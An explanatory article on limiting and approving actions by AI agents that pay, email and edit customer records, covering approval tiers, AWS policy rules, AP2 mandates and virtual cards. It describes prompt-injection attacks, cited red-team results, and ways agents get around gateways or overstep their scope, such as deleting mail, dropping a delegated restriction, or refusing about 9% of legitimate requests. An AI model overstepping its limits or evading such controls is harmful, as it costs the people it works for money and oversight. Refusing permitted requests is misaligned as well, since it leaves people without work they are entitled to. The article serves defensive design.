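# Limits and approvals for AI agents that can pay, send email and edit customer records

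## What the agent can do and where its authority can be limited

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, choosing each step itself. A tool is outside software, such as a payment service, a mail server or a customer database. The model itself only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request, known as a tool call, with arguments such as an amount or a recipient. The program around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. A company that gives an agent these tools has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may only prepare.

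Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a $60 lamp arrived with a cracked base, and asks for a refund. The email starts the agent's run. Its first tool call searches the shop's CRM (customer relationship management) database for the sender's address and retrieves a record with the customer's name, past orders and earlier complaints. A second call fetches the order, with its price and delivery date. The agent compares the complaint with the shop's returns policy, which the company has included in the prompt, the instructions the model receives with every task. If the complaint qualifies for a refund, the agent calls the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a card to credit. It then adds a note to the customer's record and calls the email tool with an address and a reply the model has written.

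The agent has made five tool calls that no employee has seen. It may have picked the wrong customer because two family members share an email address, or entered an amount of 600 instead of 60. Such errors do harm only once a tool call puts them into effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore treats the single tool call as the point at which to decide whether an action is properly authorized. The model's output is one input to that decision and should never settle it alone.

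### Least privilege

The standard rule for limiting software is least privilege, one of the design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the 1975 list to agents that send email and make payments. In their version of least privilege, a right that the agent needs for one action should lapse as soon as the action is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, to allow for human judgment. Its counterpart for agents is the approval gate, where software holds a proposed action until a person or another program decides on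 it.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a phone app than to an agent. Android offers a fixed list of permissions. An app's developer knows what the app does and picks from the list, and anyone can later analyse the code to check whether the app needs what it requests. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, only a task in ordinary language that may change halfway. The paper's example is a request to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. For that request, the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have specified that permission before the request arrived. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permission changes again, and by then the model is working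 from text that outsiders wrote.

A complaints agent falls between the two. The shop knows that the work consists of lookups, refunds, notes and replies, so it can fix that part of the agent's scope (the actions, records, recipients and amounts its permissions cover) in advance. The shop learns the customer, order and amount only when the email arrives.

Teams tend to give agents wider permissions than they need because it is convenient. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider write access than the new job requires. Teams rarely go back to narrow the role.

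### Five levels at which to narrow it

Surapani and colleagues list five levels for least privilege in agents. The coarsest is the tool inventory, the set of tools the model is given. The complaints agent needs no tool that deletes customer records or changes customers' bank details. If the shop leaves those tools out, no email can cause the agent to call them. This level is weak on its own because even a short list may contain tools with very wide powers.

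At the invocation level, software checks whether the current step needs the tool. For example, it can keep the refund tool locked until the agent has matched the email to an order, then lock it again after one refund. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that was proper as the first step of a long task may no longer be proper as the fiftieth.

Authority can also be limited through the arguments the agent passes to a tool, and most of the useful limits on payments and email are of this kind. A typical email permission allows sending to any recipient. A better email tool distinguishes a draft from a sent message, an internal recipient from an external one, and an address the company has approved from one the model has inferred. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test of agents at Amazon's AI laboratory around the gap between having permission to use a tool and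 using it within the rules. Every violation in the test set uses a tool that the agent has permission to use, so a list of forbidden tools would have caught none of them. The call breaks a rule because of an argument, a record or the circumstances, as when transfers are capped at $500 and the agent calls the transfer tool with a larger sum.

Limits at the data level restrict what a tool returns to the model. To decide on a refund, the model needs the order, the price and the delivery date, but not the customer's date of birth or a salesperson's private notes. The database tool can remove the fields it doesn't need before the model receives the record, so the reply cannot leak them.

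The last level is delegation, in which an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own tools. The sub-agent should receive no more authority than its part requires. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, but the main agent drops the read-only restriction when it passes work to a finance sub-agent. The payment service accepts the sub-agent's call because its credential is valid, and cannot detect that the user never asked for a payment.

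Even if each tool has narrow permissions, an agent may be able to combine tools to do things that no single tool allows. For example, an agent that can read the customer database and send external email can, in effect, export the database one message at a time, though neither tool has an export function. Microsoft therefore recommends analysing permissions in aggregate. Surapani and colleagues find two main gaps still unresolved, one of which is how to limit what an agent can learn or disclose by combining permitted calls.

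### Four properties and four outcomes

Any limit on a tool call has to be based on some property of the call. For an agent with these tools, the four most important properties are the amount, the recipient, the type of content and whether the action can be undone.

Amount is the simplest thing to limit, because software can compare it with a fixed number. A per-action cap sets the largest amount allowed in one tool call. A cumulative cap sets the largest total over a period, however the agent splits it. A shop with only a per-action cap of $100 would let through fifty refunds of $90 each. The recipient matters as much as the sum. A refund to the card used for the purchase returns the money to its source, while a refund to a card number supplied in an email may go to anybody.

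Content type is the kind of information in a message or database change, such as a delivery date, a promise of compensation or another customer's address. It is the hardest of the four to judge from the tool call alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that is safe when its text depends only on a public document, but unsafe when it depends on both a sensitive file and a document from an untrusted source, although the tool call looks the same in both cases. The paper's system, FORGE, therefore records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each proposed action, and blocks an external message when these include both untrusted input and sensitive data.

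An action is irreversible if the company cannot undo it. An employee can correct a wrong note in the CRM, but nobody can recall an email that the customer has read. Deletion also counts as irreversible, as in one case where an agent deleted mail from someone's inbox.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. These rules assign each action one of four outcomes based on the four properties.

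| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The call runs without prior approval; the company logs it and checks a sample | Looking up the lamp order |
| Review | The agent proposes the call, which runs only after approval | A refund above the per-action cap |
| Draft | The agent prepares the action and a person carries it out | A reply to a customer who reports an injury |
| Withheld | The agent has no tool or permission for the action | Exporting the whole customer table |

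In the review tier, the agent's software has permission to make the payment or send the message, and a person releases it with one click. In the draft tier, the agent can only prepare the text, and an employee has to open it and send it under their own name. A faulty approval screen can therefore release an action only in the review tier.

Surapani and colleagues suggest a cruder scheme that sorts actions by kind. Low-risk reads run with narrow permissions and logging, medium-risk operations pass a check at the server, and external messages, payments and deletions need fresh approval from a person. An employee in the shop would then have to approve every refund and every reply, even a two-line answer about a delivery date. Surapani and colleagues also warn that people asked for too many confirmations start to approve mechanically. The four properties allow a finer division, in which only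 large refunds need approval and a small refund to the original card goes through without it.

### Mistakes, prompt injection and enforced limits

Limits on an agent's authority should also contain harm that involves no attacker. The agent may misread an order or overreach by taking an action its task did not call for. Its own earlier correct actions can also lead it to break a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that correctly released two email addresses and then released a third, which was restricted. When the request instead followed two unrelated questions about room numbers, the same model refused it. Similarly, a shop's agent might properly answer two customers about their own orders and then answer a third person about someone else's.

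The other source is prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or record that tries to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. David C compares language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer can mark a customer's words as data, and the database engine will then never run them as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives the company's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this vulnerability and advises them to limit the damage instead.

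The problem is especially hard for a complaints agent because the untrusted text is also its task, so the shop cannot tell it to ignore what customers write. David C passes on a rule from two software developers that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A customer may ask for a refund and see their own orders, but may not set the amount or read other people's records. The refund limit therefore has to come from the order in the database, never from the email.

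A check that works 99% of the time will miss about one mistake in a hundred, but an attacker using injection can keep trying until an attempt gets through, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe. The same limit can still apply to both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for limits that hold whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, model error or a misaligned objective.

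A rule written in the prompt does not meet that standard. Shang and colleagues used a model to write requests designed to make an agent break a rule. When the agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had not seen the rules, it carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its prompt, it still did so in 13 to 15%, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary customer mail would presumably cause far fewer violations. Instructions work less well when the agent lacks the facts to apply them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 of 300 risky runs (41%).

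An enforced limit sits outside the model, either in the refund tool itself or in a gateway between the agent and the payment service. It compares 600 with the cap and stops the call, regardless of what the email contained or how the model reasoned. A check outside the model can still fail if it relies on another model's judgment. Shang and colleagues also trained a second model to judge each proposed call, and forbidden calls still got through in about 8% of the episodes. That is clearly better than relying on the prompt, but a company that wants a hard ceiling on refunds needs code that compares each amount with the cap.

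Code can enforce only what somebody has written as code, using facts available before the call runs. "Never promise compensation" is difficult to express that way, so it belongs in the prompt and, if the shop cares enough, should be backed by an approval gate. Rules can also be too coarse. Palumbo and colleagues note that a ban on all external email can block some attacks but also disables legitimate tasks, and for a complaints agent it would rule out every reply. A rule may also run exactly as written and still let a bad action through. If the customer lied about the lamp's cracked base, the order would still be real, the card would still match and $60 would still be under the cap. An employee at an approval gate would have to stop that refund, and may know no more about the lamp than the agent does.

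## A refund tool with a spending cap

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a platform for running agents called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its Policy feature checks agents' tool calls and can enforce a refund cap outside the model. When Amazon announced Policy in December 2025, its example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. AWS released the feature fully in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

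A shop could also write the cap into the refund tool's code, but AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that rules scattered across many tools become hard to audit. AgentCore's Policy feature keeps those rules in one place.

### From the agent to the refund tool

To request the $60 refund for the cracked lamp, the agent's program sends a call to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The call includes a token, a signed piece of data from the company's login system that identifies the account the agent is using.

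From here, the lamp refund follows the same steps as the $450 refund in AWS's *Policy Overview*. The gateway combines the token and the call into an authorization request with four parts: the principal (who is making the request), the action (which tool), the resource (which gateway) and the context (the arguments). It sends this request to the policy engine, which stores the company's rules and returns allow or deny. If the request is allowed, the gateway forwards the call to the refund tool, which pays the customer. Otherwise, the tool never receives the call.

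The model cannot change the account name, which comes from the token, but it does set the refund amount in its tool call. The engine checks that amount against the limit and has no record of what the lamp cost. A $500 limit therefore blocks a $600 refund when the correct amount is $60, but allows a $450 refund when the correct amount is $45.

The gateway also applies the rules when the agent requests its list of tools, before any call takes place. It leaves out tools that the rules would always block, so the model is never told about them.

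### A rule in Cedar

The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. This one adapts AWS's refund example to the shop:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "complaints-agent" &&
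  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first word makes this a rule that allows requests, and the lines in parentheses limit it to those from an account with a login token, for the refund tool, through the shop's gateway. (A real rule would have the gateway's full AWS identifier.) The `when` block adds conditions, and `&&` means all of them must hold. The token must contain a username, that username must be the complaints agent's, and the amount must be below 500.

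AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine combines several rules. The engine denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one `permit` rule matches, and denies it if no rule matches, which is known as default deny. With only the rule above, the agent could not look up an order until somebody wrote a `permit` rule for that too. This is inconvenient, but if somebody forgets a `permit` rule, the refused lookup will soon be noticed. In a system that allowed everything by default, a forgotten rule could leave a payment tool with no limit.

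A forbid rule overrides a permit rule so that nobody can lift a ban by accident. If the shop forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, a permit for loyal customers does not weaken that ban, whichever rule was written first. In an emergency, the shop can stop all refunds by adding a forbid rule with no conditions, without having to find and remove the permits. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* includes such a rule.

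However, a careless forbid can cancel a permit entirely. In one of AWS's examples, a permit lets Gold customers have refunds under $100, but a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so Gold customers get no refunds.

### A refund of exactly $500

AWS's page on Cedar gives the requirement for its example as "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but is refused because no permit matches. To match the requirement, the code should use `<=`. The text below the code correctly describes what it does as "less than $500", so the page contains both versions of the limit.

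The tests in AWS's integration examples would not catch this mistake, because they use refunds of $450 and $750, which give the same results with < or <=. A shop that works in whole dollars should test $499, $500 and $501.

Those integration examples also use mismatched names for the tool group, RefundTarget in the rule and RefundTool in the code that sets up the gateway. Unless AWS's checks reject the rule first, it matches no call, so default deny blocks the $450 refund as well. A shop that tested only whether large refunds fail would think the cap was working.

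A mistake in units can do more damage than a wrong sign. The engine compares numbers without units, and AWS's example tool accepts only whole numbers. A shop that sells lamps at $59.99 would probably have its tool count in cents, so a limit of 500 meant as dollars would cap refunds at $5. Customer complaints would reveal that mistake within a day. If the rule is in cents and the tool counts in dollars, a $500 cap becomes $50,000, and there would be no customer complaints to reveal the mistake.

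### Twenty refunds of $190

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a per-action cap of $200 allows twenty refunds of $190, a total of $3,800. The refunds may go to twenty honest customers or to one person with twenty email addresses. The agent may also have repeated a call because it misread the result. An agent that is refused a $380 refund could split it into two of $190 without anyone intending abuse.

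In August 2026 AWS added rules that take earlier calls into account, written in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a post from the same month, gives examples for a bank's customer-service agent. One is a cumulative cap, which blocks a transfer if the total of all transfer requests in the past 12 hours, including the current one, exceeds $50,000.

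With $1,000 in place of $50,000, the same rule stops the shop's refunds after five:

| Refund of $190 | Total requested | $200 per-action cap | $1,000 cap over 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $190 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5th | $950 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6th | $1,140 | Allowed | Refused |
| 20th | $3,800 | Allowed | Refused |

The window slides, so it always covers the 12 hours before the current call. Once the first five refunds are more than 12 hours old, another five can go through. AWS points out that a limit that resets at midnight needs a different control.

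Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether it adds up requests or completed payments. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word in the rule makes it add up requests instead, which blocks the third transfer.

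Counting requests is the safer choice for a cap, but it can use up the allowance on refunds that no one received, for instance when the payment service is down and the agent keeps retrying. AWS's descriptions differ on whether a denied request stays in the total. The August post counts denied attempts, while AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says a request event is recorded for "each authorized request" and lists denials as errors. After the sixth refund is denied, a $40 refund would bring the total to $1,180 if the denied request counts and $990 if it doesn't. The shop would have to test which total the system uses.

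### Rate limits and required earlier steps

A rate limit caps the number of calls rather than the total amount of money. The bank's agent may attempt no more than three refunds against the same account within one hour, so the engine refuses the fourth. The rule has to specify the account, because "three refunds an hour" could mean three for the whole bank. In a shop, a limit per customer would catch an agent that repeats a $190 refund, but not refunds spread across the twenty email addresses.

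AgentCore's gateway has a separate feature, also called rate limiting, that is meant to contain runaway computing costs. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that it caps how many requests a user sends, how much text the models process and how long connections stay open, per second or per minute. Twenty refunds spread over an afternoon would stay far below those caps.

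Other rules require an earlier step. The bank's agent may start a transfer only if it has verified the caller's identity for that account within the previous 15 minutes. The engine searches the history for a successful verification whose account matches the one in the transfer.

An approval gate can work in the same way. In AWS's example, a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge, recorded in the last 30 minutes. The agent, not the engine, requests the approval by calling a tool, and the engine looks for the answer in the history. As written, the rule does not mark the approval as used, so two refunds on the same charge within half an hour would both pass. AWS's documentation has a stricter pattern, in which a completed transfer uses up the approval and the next transfer needs a new one.

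AWS demonstrates a rule that may be the most useful of these for the complaints agent. In its example, an agent can transfer money only to a bank account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could similarly require the order number and amount in a refund call to match the order lookup. A $450 refund on a $45 order would then fail, even though it is under the cap. The rule would also block partial refunds, so those would need a separate rule or reviewer.

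### Where the count starts again

The table above holds only if all twenty refunds belong to one session, a group of calls that the agent's program labels with the same ID. According to *Temporal policies* in AWS's product documentation, totals and counts apply only within a session. A complaints agent starts a new run for each customer email, so the natural session is one email. Twenty emails then make twenty sessions with one $190 refund in each, and the $1,000 cap blocks none of the refunds.

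The shop could use one session ID for the whole day, set by the program around the model so that the model cannot change it. But the engine handles only one authorization request per session at a time, so AWS advises customers to keep sessions narrow. Adding or updating one of these rules also ends the open sessions, and the next session begins with an empty history, so an agent that had paid $950 by noon could pay almost as much again after somebody edited a rule.

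No window can exceed 24 hours, so a weekly or monthly cap isn't possible. To enforce a firm ceiling across the whole shop, the refund tool itself should add up past refunds from the payment records before it pays. The gateway's cumulative cap is still useful against a loop within one run.

### Rules generated from plain language

Few shop managers will write rules in Cedar, let alone Dogwood, so AWS offers to generate them from English. A language model splits the company's policy document into single requirements, sets aside any that the rule language cannot express, and translates the rest. Software then checks that every rule is well formed and refers only to tools and arguments that exist.

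AWS also offers a mathematical analysis of Cedar rules that finds any that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one example, a rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, when its author meant either. The analysis can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. In another example, someone adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies less often, so the comparison correctly labels the new rule "more permissive", even though the change looks like a restriction. InfoQ reports that this analysis does not work on Dogwood's conditions about past events, so the shop can't use it to check the cumulative cap, where mistakes are hardest to see.

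As AWS acknowledges, none of these checks can establish that a rule means what its author intended. "Under $500" and "$500 or less" are both valid rules, for example. A person still has to compare each sentence with its translation, and AWS's own samples show how easily the two can differ. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private bank whose agent may trade at most $60,000 per session, but the code adds up a cost field from price lookups and ignores the trades. Another rule should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with an adviser, but the code lets it trade only after such a gap.

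The post also writes its limits on trades as separate permit rules. Since one matching permit is enough, a trade that breaks the $60,000 limit can still go ahead if the agent checked the price within the last 30 seconds. The post should have written the cap as a forbid rule. A person could have made any of these mistakes as easily as a model.

A newer AWS service, Greenlight, adds a check of proposed rule changes against past calls. It was still in preview when Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) described it in December 2026. A model drafts rules from company documents and logs, and the team can see which recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. This should expose a rule that blocks ordinary refunds, but it will not expose the wrong comparison sign if the log contains no refund of exactly $500.

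### Log-only and enforcing modes

A shop can also try a rule on live traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine evaluates the rule on every request and records the result without affecting the decision. AWS also counts the requests for which enforcing the rule would have changed the decision. If a new $200 cap would have blocked forty refunds last week, the shop can review those forty before enforcing the cap. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic.

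A count of zero is weaker evidence that the rule works, because a rule with a misspelled tool name or one that adds up the wrong field also changes no decisions. The shop should send a few test refunds that the rule should block and confirm that the count goes up.

The whole engine also has a log-only setting. While it is on, the gateway lets every call through, even those that active rules deny. If a shop tests this way and forgets to switch to enforcing mode, the gateway will log the refunds the shop meant to prevent but still let them through.

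### What the gateway cannot judge

The cap applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent can read the payment service's password, for instance, it may be able to call the service directly and avoid the cap. AWS's Strands Box, described in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (October 2026), is meant to prevent this. It confines the agent to a sandbox, checks the sandbox's network traffic against the rules, and gives the agent placeholders instead of configured passwords. AWS engineer Marc Brooker admits that customers have to trust more code as a result, and that a bug in the sandbox could let an agent get past the rules.

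Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agent and the security controls, customers still need their own ways to test whether those controls work.

The engine can only allow or deny the calls it receives. It cannot correct an amount or remove a sentence from an email. It can use a classifier to check free text, as in the bank's rule against filing a dispute whose description contains a Social Security number, but the classifier returns a confidence score, so the company has to choose a cutoff. AWS also lists requirements that cannot be written as rules, such as acting in the customer's best financial interest.

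A rule mostly can't decide whether a customer deserves a refund, because nothing in the tool call or the session's history can establish whether the lamp arrived cracked. The shop could require the customer to upload a photograph before the agent can use the refund tool, but the rule would check only that something was uploaded, and somebody would still have to look at the picture.

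## Signed purchase mandates and payment cards for agents

AgentCore's gateway enforces a company's rules on the company's own tools. When an agent buys from another business, the seller and the card issuer cannot see those rules, so they cannot tell whether the buyer wanted the purchase. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, the buyer signs a mandate, a digital document that lists whom the agent may pay, for what, how much and until when. The seller and the payment companies compare each purchase with the mandate.

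AP2's original documentation had an intent mandate for purchases made in the buyer's absence, a cart mandate for a cart the buyer had approved, and a payment mandate for the card network. The current version, 0.2, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

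### A purchase with the buyer present

AP2's sample purchase is a $199 pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, if the buyer is at her phone when the agent finds the sneakers, the agent first fills a cart at the merchant. The merchant then signs the checkout, a record of the items and the price. Next, the agent asks the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the buyer's cards, which cards it can use.

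Next, the agent drafts two closed mandates. The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed record. The payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card. It also includes a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart, so no one can use the payment mandate for a different order.

The buyer sees both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. After she approves them, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both with a key that the agent cannot use. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token that stands in for the card number. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout, and the merchant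 and the processor both return signed receipts.

This purchase is in the review tier. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose when the buyer is present.

### A purchase in the buyer's absence

If the sneakers go on sale while the buyer is at work, her agent can buy them using two open mandates she signed beforehand. In the sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open payment mandate lets the agent spend up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. The matching open checkout mandate lets it buy one pair of that model in that size. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

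When the sneakers appear at $199, the agent fills the cart, signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks that the cart fits the buyer's limits on goods, and the credential provider checks the payee and the amount. If the price were $210, the credential provider would refuse to issue a token. If the merchant cannot tell whether the cart meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase.

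| Mandate | Contents | Signed by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Allowed merchants, products and quantities | Buyer | Merchant |
| Open payment | Allowed payees and cards, maximum amount, dates, total budget | Buyer | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The cart, as signed by the merchant | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
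| Closed payment | Payee, amount, card and the hash of the checkout | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

Where the third column says "Buyer", AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the buyer's behalf after she has consented on the company's screen. The sample mandates use such a provider's key. The merchant then has to trust that the provider asked her.

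### How tight the limits are

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because of prompt injection, and the mandates are meant to limit the damage. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports that researchers testing AP2 manipulated the information behind an agent's purchasing decision. An agent misled this way can make a purchase the buyer would reject, even though every signature is valid. Under the sneaker mandates, however, it could buy only those sneakers, from that merchant, for at most $200.

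An agent might buy the same items more than once under an open mandate. AP2 bars the agent from reusing the mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, but leaves enforcement to a part of the agent's own software that the model does not control. Payment companies may reject a second purchase under the same mandate, but AP2 does not require them to, so a company should ask its payment provider whether it rejects duplicates.

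The limit on purpose also covers less than its name suggests. In AP2's example, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The budget is easy to put in a mandate. The specification defines only two limits on the goods, a list of merchants and a list of product numbers with quantities, so somebody has to translate "close to the main stage" into particular ticket types. Developers can define further limits, but each one needs a precise method for checking it.

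AP2 has the same problem with units as the refund cap. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. The sneaker mandate follows the definition, using 20000 for $200. The total budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00.

### FIDO and the card networks

On April 28, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework the two companies developed together. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how a buyer gives permission, and Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a merchant, network or card issuer can check without relying on the agent company's logs. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing both contributions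 into specifications, so details may change again.

Card networks have also set terms for agent payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to April 18. According to a legal note on Mondaq, Visa requires a company whose agents place orders for users to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. In its Agentic Ready programme, Visa secured every payment with a passkey, which also helps card issuers meet European authentication rules. Mondaq reports that Mastercard has issued rules or guidance as well.

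American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer approves the agent's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and these set the scope of a payment credential that replaces the card number. The card issuer therefore learns the limits before the purchase. The framework had no live integrations at publication, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

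### Virtual cards

A company that does not want to wait for these standards can give its agent a virtual card, a card number with its own limits. *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a guide from Ramp, which sells such cards, describes how they work. The agent asks the issuer for a card and proposes limits. The issuer checks them against the company's policy and returns the card details. At each purchase the issuer checks the amount, the merchant and the number of recent payments, and declines the payment if any check fails.

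| Limit | AP2 mandate | Virtual card |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Named merchants | Merchant categories or named vendors; sometimes regions |
| Goods | Listed products and quantities | Not among the checks Ramp lists |
| Amount | Maximum per payment; total budget for repeated payments | Maximum per payment or in total |
| Uses | One purchase, unless the mandate allows repeats | One or several, with a limit per time window |
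| Expiry | Set in the mandate; AP2 recommends the shortest workable time | Set on the card, from minutes to months |
| Revocation | Through the agent's software, which should let users manage active mandates | The company cancels the card at once |

The second row shows the card's main weakness. A card limited to a single transaction still pays for the wrong item if it comes from an allowed merchant at an allowed price, although Ramp claims that such a card "eliminates any risk of error or overspending". Merchant categories are even less precise because they restrict the type of shop, not the items bought, so a card for office-supply stores would also pay for a gift card at one of them.

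An agent that can request new cards needs a combined limit across all of them. Otherwise, it could stay within a $200 limit on each of ten cards and still spend $2,000. Ramp's guide restricts which kinds of card an agent may request, so an agent that pays for cloud storage cannot get a card for office supplies. The company still has to set the combined limit in its policy with the issuer.

The card's strongest feature is revocation. If an agent starts making strange purchases, the company can cancel that agent's card without affecting any others. An expiry date also stops forgotten subscriptions from continuing to charge the card. Ramp suggests setting cards to expire after an hour for a single order of office supplies and after a year for monthly software.

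### A bank payment in which the model never sees the account

GoCardless, a British company that collects bank payments for businesses, removed payment details from the agent altogether. Its *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a live donation to the charity Trussell, made through a website's chat agent in a testing scheme run by the UK's financial regulator.

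The donor tells the agent what they want to give. The agent opens a GoCardless-hosted form inside the chat, where the donor enters their name and bank details. The agent receives only status updates such as "payer confirmed". Two tokens protect the process. One identifies the business and stays on the business's servers, outside the model's context. The other lasts for a single session and works only for the form. If either token is missing or invalid, the payment stops.

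The business also fixes the amount before the conversation starts by tying it to a product or checkout option, so the agent cannot turn a $20 donation into $200, whatever the donor or the model writes. GoCardless built these limits into its own systems because it cannot see which model a business uses, and the same instructions may work differently on another model.

The payer gives final approval for a one-off bank payment in their own banking app. The Trussell donation was a Direct Debit, which lets a business collect money from an account, so the donor confirmed it in the form and the money moved a few days later. In both cases the agent only prepares the payment, as in the draft tier.

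GoCardless asked its employees to try to break the demo. In almost 400 conversations, they faked emergencies and impersonated colleagues, and the company reports that the agent refused or returned to the subject of donations each time. Employees may be gentler than real attackers, but the outcome matters less because the agent had no bank details to reveal. The design needs a person and a screen, so it excludes voice-only agents and would not help a shop whose agent orders stock at night.

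### Who bears the loss

If an agent in the United States exceeds its instructions, who loses the money depends largely on how the agent paid. Mondaq's note distinguishes three sets of rules, none of them specific to AI agents.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the law presumes that the consumer authorized the agent's transfers, even those the consumer didn't intend. The consumer is responsible unless someone had already told the bank that the agent's authority was revoked, or the bank broke its own security procedures.

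Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, gives buyers more scope to dispute a charge. A charge counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. This gives customers who only dislike the agent's choice a reason to describe the purchase as a failed delivery.

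Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. It matters most to a company whose agent pays suppliers from its bank account. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it. Suppose the lamp shop's agent uses the shop's valid credentials to send $4,000 to the wrong business. If the bank followed the agreed procedure, the shop has to get the money back from the recipient.

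The shop might try to recover the loss from the company that provides the agent. Mondaq expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A signed mandate would be evidence of what the user approved, but it would contain no rule about connection times.

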